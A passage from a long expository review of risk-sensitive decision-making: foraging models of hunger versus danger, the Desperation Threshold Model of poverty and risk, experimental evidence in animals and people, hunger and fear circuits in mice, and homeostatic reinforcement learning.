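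In Stephens's model, the bird must commit to one option at dawn. A bird that can switch between options should reapply the rule at every moment, comparing its needs with its present reserves plus what it can expect to gain in the time left. If the two are equal at dawn, a bird that must commit has a 50% chance of surviving the night. McNamara and Houston report that free switching raises this to σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂), where σ₂ belongs to the more variable option. With the figures in the table, that is 80%. Switching helps this much because the bird can use the more variable option only while it is behind and change to the less variable one as soon as it is ahead.

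The same reasoning applies when the waiting time varies instead of the amount of food. Suppose a bird needs six items in an hour to survive. If it chooses a kind that always takes twelve minutes to obtain, it will get only five in the hour and starve, so it should prefer a kind whose delay may be shorter.

### When a hungry animal should avoid variance

The energy budget rule depends on starvation happening only at a set time. A bird that starves only at night, for example, can let its reserves run very low at noon without harm. But if an animal dies as soon as its reserves reach zero, a run of bad luck can kill it at any time.

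McNamara and Houston analyse an animal that gains one unit of reserves with probability p in each period, loses one with probability q, and otherwise stays the same. If p is larger than q and the animal starts with x units, its chance of ever starving is (q/p) to the power x. A steady food source with p = 0.2 and q = 0.1 and a variable one with p = 0.5 and q = 0.4 both add a tenth of a unit per period on average. An animal with two units of reserves has a 25% chance of eventually starving on the steady source and a 64% chance on the variable one. The steady source is better at every level of reserves, so even an animal close to starvation has no reason to gamble.

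If bad weather may interrupt the animal's feeding, it needs enough reserves to last until the weather clears, and that need acts as a new threshold. In one example that McNamara and Houston describe, the best policy is to avoid variance when reserves are very low, seek it when they are slightly higher, and avoid it again when they are high. The leanest animals could starve even without an interruption, so they must avoid that risk first.

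What the animal does with its food also matters. If energy beyond what it can store goes straight into producing young, the predictions can reverse completely:

| Situation | Low reserves | High reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Must reach a threshold by dusk | Seek variance | Avoid variance |
| Must never run out; food sufficient on average | Avoid variance | Avoid variance |
| Must never run out; food insufficient on average | May seek variance | Avoid variance |
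| Surplus becomes young; food sufficient, other causes of death present | Avoid variance | Seek variance |
| Surplus becomes young; food insufficient on average | Seek variance | Seek variance |

In the fourth row, a well-fed animal may die tomorrow of something other than hunger, so it has less reason to protect its reserves and more reason to try for a surplus today. McNamara and Houston conclude that no universal model describes how foragers should respond to variance. To predict a forager's response, we need to know what the food is for and how the animal might die.

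Even where the rule holds, an animal that breaks it may survive almost as well. In McNamara and Houston's model of a small bird with a day and night cycle, a bird that always chose the steady food died only slightly more often than one following the optimal policy, while a bird that always chose the variable food died much more often. Few birds fall so far behind that gambling becomes their best option, and most of those die anyway. Natural selection for caution is therefore much stronger than selection for gambling.

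Lim and colleagues reach a related conclusion from the z-score. They set the threshold at 1 and the variable option's standard deviation at 0.33. If a bird expects reserves of 1.1, choosing the variable option over a sure one lowers its chance of survival by about 38 percentage points. The loss is about 6 points at 1.5 and close to zero at 2.3. They argue that the rule should govern behaviour only near the threshold, because animals further away might do almost anything without much harm. This is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder to refute, because a researcher can explain a failed prediction by supposing that the animals were too far from the threshold for the choice to affect their survival much.

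### Having more to lose

Asset protection concerns danger and does not need a threshold. Colin Clark, who named the principle in 1994, used a dynamic model to predict that an animal should accept less danger as it builds up assets such as size or fat, and generally more danger later in the feeding season.

The effect of season is easiest to see in fish of the same size. Suppose a fish grows half a gram a day, and its value at the end of the season is proportional to its size. A 10-gram fish with 40 days left can expect to reach 30 grams, so an extra gram now raises its expected final value by about 3%. With 10 days left, it can expect to reach 15 grams, so an extra gram raises that value by about 7%. The fish has less to lose later in the season and should then accept about twice as much danger per gram.

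But a fish that grows on schedule should not get bolder. After 30 days the first fish weighs 25 grams and still expects to reach 30, so an extra gram is worth the same 3%. The fish should become more cautious as its assets grow and less cautious as the season passes, and under constant conditions these two effects cancel out, as the Risk-spreading Theorem implies. Clark's second prediction therefore applies to a fish that is small for the date.

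Reinhardt (2002), in *Asset protection in juvenile salmon*, built a version of Clark's model in which growth depends on temperature and body size. It gave the same results as Clark's when growing conditions were steady and winter survival rose linearly with size. When Reinhardt added field data, the effect of assets became stronger, but the seasonal pattern changed fundamentally. For example, poor feeding in midsummer led the model's salmon to feed harder in spring, before the shortage began.

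The principle also does not settle which animals should respond most to their own condition. In *Life stage shapes condition-dependent foraging under predation risk in an electric fish*, Poon and Crampton (2026) studied the sand knifefish, which lives for two years in Amazonian streams and breeds in a single season at the end of its life. A thin adult has little time to recover before breeding, whereas a thin juvenile has about a year. They therefore expected condition to affect boldness more in adults than in juveniles, and found this in their experiments. Earlier studies of other species had more often found the reverse.

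The *state-dependent safety* hypothesis drops the assumption, made so far, that the same act is equally dangerous for every animal. An animal in good condition may be faster, stronger or harder to swallow, so that feeding in the open is less dangerous for it. This hypothesis therefore predicts that animals in good condition will be bolder, whereas asset protection predicts that they will be more cautious. *Poor nutritional condition promotes high-risk behaviours* (Moran, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues, 2021) compares the two hypotheses because their predictions are opposite.

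Both can follow from the rule for the vole in cover. The vole should come out if its chance of being killed is less than the value the food adds divided by the value the vole would have after eating. Suppose food would raise a strong vole's chance of surviving the winter from 0.80 to 0.84 and a weak vole's from 0.40 to 0.48. The strong vole should accept up to about a 5% chance of death, and the weak one up to about 17%. If the danger is 10% for both, only the weak vole should come out. If it is 3% for the strong vole and 20% for the weak one, only the strong vole should. An observer might then call the strong vole bold, although it will accept less danger than the weak one. To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers have to know how dangerous an act is for each animal.

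The two hypotheses also differ in what happens to an animal that has fallen behind. Dingemanse and Wolf (2010), in *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, explain that under asset protection, animals with little to lose feed boldly, and the survivors build up assets and become more careful, so the gap between them and the others shrinks. Under state-dependent safety, animals in good condition can feed more because they are safer, which improves their condition further and widens the gap. The animals that most need food then face the greatest danger in getting it. The review *Animal personality in multiple stressor environments* adds that asset protection may therefore explain short-term differences in boldness between animals but not long-term ones.

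### The desperation threshold

Thresholds also matter to people. *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2026) tries to reconcile findings that link poverty with avoiding risk and findings that link it with taking risk. Its Desperation Threshold Model assumes that some basic needs are all or nothing. For example, a tenant who pays 90% of the rent can still be evicted. An extra dollar is therefore worth little to someone who still couldn't pay the full rent, a great deal to someone who now can, and little to someone who has already paid. Utility (how well off a person is) forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against resources.

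Du Buisson de Courson (2026), in *The desperation threshold*, a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the article, describes this curve as a cliff with a *rock bottom* below it, where further losses hardly matter. Risk in the model means variance, and its effects follow from the shape of the curve. Here is an invented example in which the cliff lies between £200 and £300:

| Resources | £0 | £100 | £200 | £300 | £400 | £500 |
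|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 2 | 10 | 90 | 98 | 100 |

Someone with £300 should refuse a coin toss for £100, because losing would lower their utility by 80 points and winning would raise it by only 8. They should refuse even if the prize would take them to the maximum utility of 100, because the average of 10 and 100 is 55, which is below their current 90. Someone with £200 should accept the coin toss, because they could gain 80 points and lose only 8. They should even accept a 10% chance of winning £100 with a 90% chance of losing £100. That bet loses £80 on average but raises their expected utility from 10 to 10.8. Someone with £400 would lose only a little expected utility by tossing the coin.

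The thesis expresses this as a *risk premium*, the average profit a gamble must offer before a person should take it. The premium is large just above the threshold, negative just below it and close to zero far above it. Small changes in income can therefore switch a poor person between extreme caution and gambling, but they make no difference to a rich one. The model predicts that poor people will vary more than rich people in how much risk they take, from person to person and from month to month.

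Prospect Theory, the best-known psychological account of choices under risk, also predicts that people switch between caution and gambling, but for a different reason. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and avoid risk more when choosing between gains than between losses. In the Desperation Threshold Model, people judge an outcome by where it leaves them relative to their needs. A rich investor who has just lost £10,000 might gamble to win it back under Prospect Theory, but has no reason to do so under the threshold model.

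The model makes clear predictions only if researchers know where the threshold is. Otherwise, they could count either more or less risk-taking after a loss of income as support. Du Buisson de Courson replies that some patterns would still contradict the model, such as people with middling resources taking the most risks, and that experimenters can set the threshold themselves. The threshold can also move with income. The thesis reports that the income people think they need rises about half as fast as their actual income.

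If theft offers a way over the threshold, a person at rock bottom may find it worthwhile even when punishment is likely. In a 2021 formal model by de Courson and Nettle, harsher punishment beyond a minimal level did not reduce theft, because people at rock bottom had nothing more to lose. In some circumstances it increased theft, by pushing people who were briefly desperate further below the threshold. People who steal in this position resemble the forager that needs 9 units, except that theft also harms a victim, and this harm affects the thief's decision only if the thief cares about it.

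A person at rock bottom ends up little worse off after losing a gamble, so they have little reason to avoid variance. They may still have good reason to avoid danger. The forager that survived 70% of hungry nights was right to stay at the safe site, because being killed would have taken away that 70% chance. Falling behind makes an animal or a person indifferent to a danger only if what they would lose is already worth nothing to them.

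### Taking the threshold away

Suppose the four-round forager has no target to reach, every unit of food it brings home is worth the same, and the forager loses all of it if it dies. In the last round, a forager with h units can expect to bring home h + 1 if it chooses the safe site and 0.9 × (h + 2) if it chooses the dangerous one. The dangerous site is better if h is below 8, and the safe site is better if h is above 8. The forager still becomes more careful as it gathers more food, so asset protection doesn't need a threshold. State-dependent safety doesn't need one either, because it requires only a link between condition and danger.

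The energy budget rule no longer holds if each extra unit of food adds the same value, with no threshold to reach. A certain 3 units and an even chance of 0 or 6 are then worth the same to every forager, however far behind it is. If each unit were worth slightly less than the one before, every forager should take the certain 3. Without a threshold, the Desperation Threshold Model would also give poor people no reason to gamble, because in that model they gamble to reach a steep rise in value just above their current resources.

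The threshold doesn't have to be a perfect step. A bird slightly short of fat may live through a mild night, and a landlord may overlook rent that is a few pounds short. McNamara and Houston report that when they replaced the step at dusk with a smooth but steep rise, the bird's best policy still switched from steady to variable food along nearly the same line.

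## Do animals and people behave as the models say?

The models predict that a hungry animal will usually accept more danger to get food. They also predict that it will prefer a variable amount of food when a steady amount would not meet its needs. Experiments support the prediction about danger fairly well, though with many exceptions, but most experiments do not show the switch to variable amounts.

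### Hunger and danger

The broadest evidence on danger comes from a review by Moran and colleagues, which compared asset protection with state-dependent safety. They screened 5,453 records for experiments that changed animals' diets and then, in a separate trial, measured how the animals responded to predators, strange objects or unfamiliar places. They excluded humans and domesticated species, which left 126 studies with 1,297 comparisons between underfed and better-fed groups. *Hunger encourages risk-taking* (2020), a news report on the review, says it covered over 100 species, including spiders, insects, crustaceans, fish, amphibians and birds.

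For each comparison, the researchers divided the underfed group's average risk-taking by the better-fed group's and took the logarithm, so that doubling and halving would count equally. The average was 0.23, which means underfed animals took 26% more risk, with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 38%. When the researchers accounted for related species tending to behave alike, the average stayed the same and the interval widened to between 9% and 46%. Before collecting the data, they had registered a prediction of no clear overall effect, because they expected some mechanisms to increase risk-taking and others to reduce it.

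Results vary widely around the average. About 98% of the variation reflects real differences between species, studies and methods, and the rest is sampling error. In a new experiment, underfed animals could plausibly take anywhere from 59% less risk than well-fed ones to nearly four times as much. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one in three goes in the opposite direction to the average.

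Much depends on what the researchers measured:

| Behaviour | Difference in underfed animals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding near a predator or signs of one | +112% | +70% to +164% |
| Feeding in an unfamiliar place | +43% | +22% to +68% |
| Other responses to a predator | +21% | +2% to +43% |
| Exploring an unfamiliar place | +12% | −5% to +32% |
| Leaving a refuge for an unfamiliar place | +3% | −21% to +35% |

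The models describe feeding near a predator, and this situation shows by far the largest effect. Some of that effect may be appetite, because hungry animals eat more even when they are safe. To separate appetite from tolerance of danger, researchers have to test hungry and well-fed animals both with and without a threat. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* reports an experiment of this kind, in which mice left a shelter to collect drops of liquid food. Before there was any threat, hungry mice already collected more than well-fed ones. The researchers then added a fake predator that charged noisily at any mouse crossing an invisible line. The well-fed mice almost stopped collecting food, while the hungry ones still collected some.

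On average, these results favour asset protection over state-dependent safety. Moran and colleagues had expected state-dependent safety to show up in responses to predators, since a well-fed animal should be harder to catch, but underfed animals were bolder there too. The experiments suggest that the exchange rate V'(x)/V(x) rises with hunger, but they don't show whether this is because underfed animals have more to gain from a meal (higher V'), less to lose (lower V), or both. Asset protection also suggests that long-lived species, with more future to protect, should differ from short-lived ones, but the review found no clear effect of lifespan.

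Age made more difference. Underfeeding raised risk-taking by 35% in juveniles but by only 13% in adults, and the confidence interval for adults included zero. Poon and Crampton's knifefish are therefore unusual in that condition affected adults more than juveniles, as their short adult lives would suggest.

The true average is probably below 26%. Moran and colleagues asked researchers for missing data. The studies whose results they could get only this way showed an effect of 11%, compared with 27% for fully published studies. We would expect such a gap if researchers tend to leave out results that show no effect.

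### Bolder animals are not always in more danger

The review measured behaviour rather than deaths, so it can't show how much extra danger the underfed animals accepted. *State-dependent foraging among social fish in a risky environment* (2019) describes an experiment that recorded both. Groups of goldfish, half of them underfed and half well fed, had to leave a refuge to find food while a little egret hunted them. The underfed fish went out more often, tended to emerge at the front of the group and ate more, but the egret did not kill them at a higher rate. It rarely caught the first fish to emerge, preferred to attack groups of three or more and often caught fish in the confusion after a missed strike.

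The underfed goldfish behaved as the models predict, but an observer might have wrongly assumed that the leading fish faced the most danger. To estimate an exchange rate, researchers need to know the death rate for each choice, which Gilliam and Fraser measured beforehand for their creek chub.

Two studies of giant clams on the same reef in French Polynesia reached opposite conclusions. A giant clam gets its energy from algae in its tissues and from particles it filters out of the water. It must open its shell for both, which exposes its flesh to triggerfish and octopuses. In both studies, researchers rubbed each clam with the eraser end of a pencil and timed how long it took to reopen. A clam that reopens sooner accepts more danger to feed.

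Hayes, Hollander and colleagues, in *Cautious clams?* (2021), fixed black covers over some clams to block the light, and transparent covers over others, which slowed the water but let most of the light through. They expected the darkened clams to reopen sooner because less light would leave them short of energy. After six hours, there was no difference in how long the clams hid. After about two days, in a new set of 30 clams, the darkened ones hid about three times as long as those without covers. A longer trial on 11 clams suggested the same effect but was too small to be conclusive.

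In *Nutrient enrichment alters risk assessment in Giant clams* (2022), Barbee, Lin and colleagues tried to give clams more energy instead. They tied socks of slow-release fertiliser beside some of their 60 clams to feed the algae, and socks of gravel beside others as a control. Based on the earlier result, they expected the fertilised clams to hide for less time. All the clams hid for less time as they got used to the pencil, but by the last day of testing the fertilised ones were hiding longer than the rest.

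Fertilised clams hid longer, which fits asset protection, but so did darkened clams, which seems to contradict it. Barbee and colleagues suggest that the darkened clams may have responded as if it were night, when giant clams are sluggish, or may have had too little energy to move normally. The second explanation would be consistent with state-dependent safety, because opening is more dangerous for a clam that can't shut again quickly.

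Both teams inferred the clams' energy levels from the treatments. Barbee and colleagues tested stamina by touching 45 clams four times in a row, and the fertiliser made no difference. The conflict may therefore come from side effects of darkness and fertiliser, so it is weak evidence against the models. But other animals are exceptions too. Barbee and colleagues cite starved tadpoles that fed less than well-fed ones under threat, and tube-dwelling worms that hid for longer when starved.

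### Why extra food might make a jay bolder

Gray jays are harder to explain. Each bird stores tens of thousands of food items and depends on them almost entirely through the winter. In an experiment published in 2007, jays could take one raisin from 5 cm inside a tunnel or three raisins from 45 cm inside an adjacent one. The deeper raisins took longer to fetch, giving a predator more time to strike. After the researchers increased the jays' hoards, the birds tended to choose the deeper raisins *more* often, although only one ever preferred them to the single raisin.

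Nevai, Waite and Passino (2007), in *State-dependent choice and ecological rationality*, try to explain this with an S-shaped curve for V(x), like the utility curve in the Desperation Threshold Model. Extra raisins help a jay most when its hoard is near the amount it needs for the winter.

The S-shape is not enough by itself, because for the curves that Nevai and colleagues use, V'(x)/V(x) still falls steadily as the hoard grows. A jay that always chose the best option would therefore become more careful. Their model also assumes that jays make mistakes, especially when the options differ little in value, and that they lean towards the safer option unless the other is clearly better. When the hoard is tiny, both options are worth almost nothing, so the lean towards safety determines the choice. A somewhat larger hoard makes the three raisins valuable enough to outweigh it.

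In one setting of the model, where V reaches half its maximum at 1,000 stored items, a jay chooses the deeper raisins about 15% of the time when it has 200 items, 40% with 800 and 10% with 1,500. Extra food makes the bird bolder up to a point, then more careful.

An animal that makes no mistakes can also become bolder when it gets food. The forager that needed 9 units in four rounds did best by staying at the safe site and hoping for a mild night. If it is given one unit, it needs only 8 more, which four dangerous visits would provide, so it should now accept the danger.

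This result is hard to reconcile with the model because a jay with tens of thousands of stored items should be well past the steep part of the curve, in the range where extra food makes it more careful. Nevai and colleagues reply that theft and decay may have left a much smaller usable hoard, or that a jay may judge its hoard only by what it has stored recently. These guesses are reasonable, but Nevai and colleagues made them after seeing the result, and they set one of the model's constants using the birds' own choices. A better test would be to give the same extra food to jays with small and large usable hoards. Under the model, jays with small hoards should become bolder and those with large hoards more careful.

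### Do hungry animals gamble?

The models' predictions about variance have much less support. In 2013 Kacelnik and El Mouden reviewed more than three decades of experiments on the energy budget rule, which predicts that animals will switch from steady food to variable food when their expected intake falls short of need. Early results supported the rule, but most studies since have failed to show the switch. The proportion of failures has risen over time, even though journals are probably more likely to publish positive results.

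Lim and colleagues count 35 studies in that review that manipulated the animals' energy budgets, and 10 of them support the rule. The animals consistently avoided variance in 8 of the 35, avoided it to some extent in 11 and did not avoid it in 16.

Kacelnik and El Mouden argue that researchers should not have expected the switch, because the rule assumes that an animal knows the odds, while a bird in an experiment has to learn them. If a feeder gives eight seeds or none with equal probability, nearly a third of birds will find food there at most once in their first four visits, so it will seem like a poor feeder to them. A bird that then stops going there will never learn that the feeder gives as much on average as one that always gives four seeds.

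According to Scalar Utility Theory, memory biases animals towards food sources that give a steady amount. The theory starts from Weber's law, which here means that an animal's memory of an amount becomes less precise in proportion to the amount. Suppose a variable feeder gives three items or seven with equal probability. A bird's memories of three cluster tightly, while its memories of seven spread out, so the single amount it recalls most often is about three. If it compares that with a feeder that always gives five, it will choose the steady feeder however hungry it is.

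Lim and colleagues object that such a bird would make mistakes that lose it a lot of food. If the variable feeder gave four or eight items, an average of six, the bird would still compare four with five and choose the steady feeder. It would give up a sixth of its food, and natural selection should work against that. They also point out that only the 8 studies with consistent avoidance of variance fit Scalar Utility Theory, while 10 fit the energy budget rule. That is a very small lead, and both theories fail in most of the studies.

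The gradual version of the rule applies only near the threshold, so something else, such as breeding, may decide the choice further away. Suppose an animal needs one unit of reserves to survive and three to breed, and expects to have 2.9. It will almost certainly survive whether it chooses steady or variable food, but only variable food gives it a chance to breed. It should therefore choose variable food even though it is well fed, which the original rule does not predict.

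Body size may also explain some of the failures. Experiments on larger species are more likely to contradict the rule, and a large animal can usually survive a day without enough food. Lim and colleagues also cite Shafir's 2000 reanalysis of many of the same experiments, which found that the rule did predict the direction of animals' preferences. The strength of a preference depended on how large the variance was relative to the average amount of food.

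The gradual version fits more of the data, but this is partly because it is harder to refute. Researchers could test it by moving the same animals closer to a known threshold and seeing whether their preferences become stronger. Lim and colleagues cite two studies that found graded preferences within individual animals, which is encouraging but still little evidence for a general rule.

### Poverty and gambling

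de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, tested the Desperation Threshold Model on 472 adults, 232 in France and 240 in the UK. The participants answered a monthly survey for up to a year. Each time, they made seven choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a certain sum, which ranged from €100 to €700. Someone who cared only about the average would gamble when the certain sum was below €400. The participants took 2.3 of the seven gambles on average.

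If the model is right, a graph of gambling against resources should be V-shaped, with its lowest point just above the threshold. The study measured resources in two ways. One compared household income with unavoidable costs such as rent and energy. The other used people's own estimates of their risk of destitution, or of losing their home or job.

Only one of the four main analyses clearly supported the V-shape. It fitted two straight lines, meeting at a turning point, to people's own estimates. Only 3.9% of responses lay below that point, but the relationship there was 19 times steeper than above it. A smooth curve fitted to the same estimates was not significantly better than a single straight line. When the researchers used income and costs instead, people with fewer resources took fewer gambles, and the relationship was almost a straight line. Fitting two joined lines to the income and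 cost data did produce a V, but only 1% of responses lay below the turning point, too few to confirm the slope there.

The study found clearer evidence that both extremes are commoner among people with the fewest resources:

| | All responses | Lowest 5% by income and costs | Lowest 5% by own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused every gamble | 17.4% | 34.7% | 23.7% |
| Took more than four gambles | 6% | 8.4% | 12% |

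Anyone who took more than four gambles turned down a guaranteed sum of at least €500 for a gamble worth €400 on average. All the differences from the full sample are statistically significant except the 8.4%. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because people with few resources did not give more inconsistent answers, and those with the most resources gave fewer extreme answers.

The lowest 5% contains only about 240 responses, and one person could have given as many as 12 of them. The 12% in the last column is therefore about 29 answers, from an unknown and probably smaller number of people. The gambles were also imaginary, and nobody could end up with less than they started with. They measured attitudes to variance in gains and involved no danger.

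Willingness to gamble could also affect wealth, since people who gamble and lose become poor, while people who refuse every gamble may miss chances to become richer. De Courson and colleagues reply that individuals' answers changed a good deal over the year, so a fixed taste for gambling can't explain everything. But participants tended to take fewer gambles when their own resources fell, which fits caution above a threshold better than desperation below it. By contrast, older Americans who depended heavily on social security were more willing to take risks shortly before a payment arrived than at other times.

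To examine the model's assumptions, Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues surveyed 300 people in Britain and interviewed 14 people in France with very low incomes (*Living on the Edge*, 2026). Most of those just above the threshold put safety first. Risky or antisocial acts such as cheating and stealing appeared only in rare cases of severe hardship where people had no outside support.

Many participants could turn to other people or to institutions when money ran short, so someone whose income is below the threshold may still be able to meet their basic needs. This may be one reason income and costs did not reveal a V-shape even though people's own estimates did.

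The model predicts behaviour better when researchers set the threshold. In laboratory games, participants who must reach a target number of points to be paid tend to gamble more when below it and less when above it. Radkani, Holton and colleagues (2023), in *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, set up small experimental societies and found more stealing when players fell below a threshold. Players in such games know the target, which fits Kacelnik and El Mouden's point about learning. People seem able to behave as the model predicts when they know where the threshold is, but outside the laboratory they may be unsure where it is or how likely a gamble is to get them over it.

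### Foraging under a virtual threat

Other laboratory games put people in a position more like a redshank's. *Human Hippocampus Arbitrates Approach-Avoidance Conflict* describes a game in which players collect money tokens on a grid while a predator sleeps in one corner. If the predator wakes and catches a player, that player loses every token from the round. Players learned to distinguish three predators that posed different levels of threat. *The effects of hydrocortisone and yohimbine on human behavior in approach-avoidance conflicts* describes a later version, in which the predator wakes in either 20% or 60% of rounds and moves at least two and a half times as fast as the player.

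Players who are caught lose the tokens they have already collected, so the game creates the conditions for asset protection. Suppose one last token appears. A player who already has one token would end up with two or none, so going for it raises average winnings if the chance of being caught is below 50%. A player with five tokens should go only if that chance is below about 17%. *The Cognitive Architecture of Anxiety-Like Behavioral Inhibition* varied the threat level and the number of tokens at stake separately, and timed how long players hesitated before going for the next token. Varying the two separately makes it possible to distinguish caution about a more dangerous predator from caution about having more to lose.

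Howlett, Simmons and colleagues (2026), in *The diminishing returns of distance*, gave 40 adults a more open problem. A wolf hunted the players on a two-dimensional map. They chose among five actions each turn, which let them make small trade-offs between richer food and distance from the wolf. In the model that best fitted their choices, each extra step away from the wolf was worth less than the one before. For example, if perceived threat were proportional to one divided by distance, moving from one step away to two would halve it, while moving from nine to ten would reduce it by only a tenth.

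People therefore seem to weigh food against danger by degrees, as the exchange rate requires. But a captured player only loses tokens and starts again in the next round, which is a mild penalty compared with death. The games also seldom include starvation. *Context-dependent feature modulation shapes human decision policies in approach–avoidance conflicts* describes one in which players must keep their energy above zero over a series of "days", losing one point by waiting and two by foraging without success. But with only 29 participants, it is a small test of how people respond to their own reserves.

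### Which predictions are reliable enough to use?

The most reliable prediction is that a hungry animal will accept more danger to get food than a well-fed one. This is a sound default for a group of animals, but a poor guide to how a particular species or individual will respond. To predict that, researchers need to know how dangerous getting the food is for that animal and whether the food could bring it within reach of a threshold.

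The energy budget rule is not reliable enough to use in the same way. It still describes well what a forager *should* do if it knows the odds and has to reach a target by a fixed time. Without evidence that an animal meets those conditions, it would be a mistake to assume that falling behind will make it gamble.

Most people in poverty are probably cautious. The French and British data also give good reason to expect their behaviour to vary more than that of people with more resources, with a minority taking gambles that lose money on average. The point at which people switch from caution to gambling is much less certain, because it depends on needs and sources of support that income figures don't capture.

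## How do brains settle conflicts between drives, and can the method be copied?

The optimality models don't explain how a nervous system chooses between actions. Some of a bird's signals reflect its reserves and others reflect danger, but the bird can do only one thing at a time. *Need-based prioritization of behavior* describes drives as competing for expression when an animal can't satisfy both.

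In *winner-take-all* competition, the strongest drive takes control and the others have no effect. If a vole's hunger has a strength of 6 and its fear a strength of 5, it comes out and feeds exactly as it would if its fear were 1. If its fear then rises to 7, it goes back to cover. Winner-take-all competition produces decisive behaviour, but it can also make an animal dither. If food and water are far apart and hunger is only just stronger than thirst, a few bites make thirst the stronger drive, and the animal sets off for the water before it has eaten enough. The animal dithers less if the winning drive keeps control until it falls well below the other drive.

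In *blending*, every drive contributes to the action in proportion to its strength. A deer that keeps feeding but looks up more often does something like this. Blending comes closer to the exchange rate, since slightly more danger makes the animal slightly more careful. It fails when the action halfway between two good ones is useless, as when a vole with food to its left and a burrow to its right runs straight ahead and reaches neither.

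One drive can also weaken another before they compete. Suppose each unit of hunger reduces fear by 10% of its original strength. A weasel that produces a fear of 8 in a well-fed vole then produces a fear of only 3.2 in a vole with a hunger of 6, so hunger wins 6 to 3.2. Without this adjustment, fear would have won 8 to 6. The adjustment does not choose an action, so a brain that uses it still needs competition or blending.

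### Switching hunger on in a fed mouse

The best evidence that hunger reduces fear comes from AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. According to *Neuropeptides at the crossroad of fear and hunger*, they respond to signs of energy shortage such as falling blood sugar and rising ghrelin, a hormone from the stomach. Activating them makes an animal eat, and silencing them makes it stop. Researchers can therefore make a well-fed mouse behave as if hungry without changing its energy reserves.

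The review *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa?* concludes that stimulating these neurons is enough to make animals seek food despite a competing drive, such as avoiding a threat. Jikomes and colleagues showed this in 2016 in fed mice that had learned how to get food. When the researchers stimulated the neurons beforehand, the mice sought food under threat. The same year, Burnett and colleagues compared hunger with several rival drives in *Hunger-Driven Motivational State Competition*. Hunger suppressed thirst, anxiety, innate fear and interest in other mice, but often only when the mice could reach food.

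Another experiment, *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects*, used two standard tests of anxiety. One is an open arena, where anxious mice keep to the walls. The other is a raised maze with two walled arms and two exposed ones, where they avoid the exposed arms. Mice that had fasted for 24 hours were much less anxious than those that had fasted for 12 hours or eaten freely. The researchers then gave the AgRP neurons artificial receptors that let a drug switch them on or off. Switching them on made fed mice less anxious, and switching them off in fasted mice removed some of hunger's calming effect.

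Like many experiments on underfed animals, these tests can't fully separate weaker fear from stronger appetite, but there is chemical evidence for both. *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation* describes neuropeptide Y, which AgRP neurons produce, as the signalling molecule most strongly linked to both increased hunger and reduced anxiety.

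Fear can also suppress hunger. Miralpeix, Eraso‐Pichot and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic POMC Neurons Gate the Fear‐Feeding Trade‐Off*, taught fasted mice to expect a threat and then activated POMC neurons, which help control feeding. This suppressed feeding during the threat, even though the mice were hungry. When two drives suppress each other, the slightly stronger one tends to increase its lead, so the result can be close to winner-take-all.

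A fed mouse accepts more danger when its AgRP neurons are active, even though its reserves, and therefore the exchange rate V'(x)/V(x), have not changed. The mouse's brain evidently relies on a signal that normally tracks its reserves. An artificial agent that relied on a similar signal would have the same weakness, because a faulty battery gauge could make it take too many risks with a full battery.

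Natural selection can tune how strongly hunger suppresses fear because a mouse with the wrong balance may starve or be eaten. The hospital's agent is not harmed when its own balance is wrong, so a designer would have to correct it.

### A fish ruled by hunger or fear

Giske and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of the Emotion System on Adaptive Behavior*, built a winner-take-all mechanism into simulated fish and let it evolve. The fish compete for food but are safer in groups. A fish's genes determine how strongly its perceptions contribute to hunger or fear. The winning drive becomes the state of the whole animal and narrows its attention, so a hungry fish and a frightened fish in the same place use different information to decide where to go.

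The populations evolved to assess food and danger in broadly similar ways, but individuals differed in personality, which led them to occupy different places. Narrowed attention sometimes affected growth and survival more than where a fish went. In a 2014 follow-up, *The emotion system promotes diversity and evolvability*, separate populations evolved similar behaviour from different genes, because different settings of the lower-level responses can produce the same choice.

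The simulations show that a simple competition between hunger and fear is enough for fish to survive in the modelled environment, but not that real fish brains work this way. This limit matters to anyone who copies the mechanism, because two agents that behave alike in a familiar environment may follow different rules and behave differently in a new one.

### Reward as the relief of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put an animal's needs into the reward itself. Each internal variable, such as energy or temperature, has a set point. In their theory, the "drive" is a single number, D, which measures how far all the variables together are from their set points. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces D:

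reward = D before − D after.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, uses a simple version in which D is the sum of the squared needs. Here is what two units of food are worth to an agent whose only variable is energy:

| Energy shortfall | D before eating | D after eating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same food is worth two and a half times as much to an agent 6 units short of its set point as to one 3 units short. An agent at its set point loses by eating, because too much energy is as bad as too little. The first result depends on squaring the distance from the set point. If D were the plain distance, the food would be worth 2 in both of the top rows.

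Over a whole run, the rewards add up to D at the start minus D at the end, because the intermediate values cancel out. An agent that ate immediately would therefore get the same total as one that ate at the last moment. To favour a prompt return to the set point, Keramati and Gutkin rely on discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, with discounting, maximising reward is mathematically equivalent to minimising the agent's deviation from its set points over time.

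Suppose a safe site offers one unit of food and a dangerous site offers two. For an agent 6 units short, the dangerous site is worth 20 points of reward and the safe one 11. If energy is the only variable and injury doesn't interfere with later feeding, the agent prefers the dangerous site whether the chance of injury there is 1% or 90%. Hunger strengthens this preference, but the agent has no penalty for injury to weigh against the extra 9 points.

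Adding injury as a second variable changes this. Suppose the dangerous site carries a 30% chance of an injury of size 4, which adds 16 to D in an uninjured agent, for an average loss of 4.8. An agent 6 units short should still go to the dangerous site, since the extra food is worth 9. An agent 3 units short should stay at the safe site, since the extra food is worth only 3. If the hungrier agent already had an injury of size 4, another would add 48 to D, for an average loss of 14.4, so it should also stay at the safe site.

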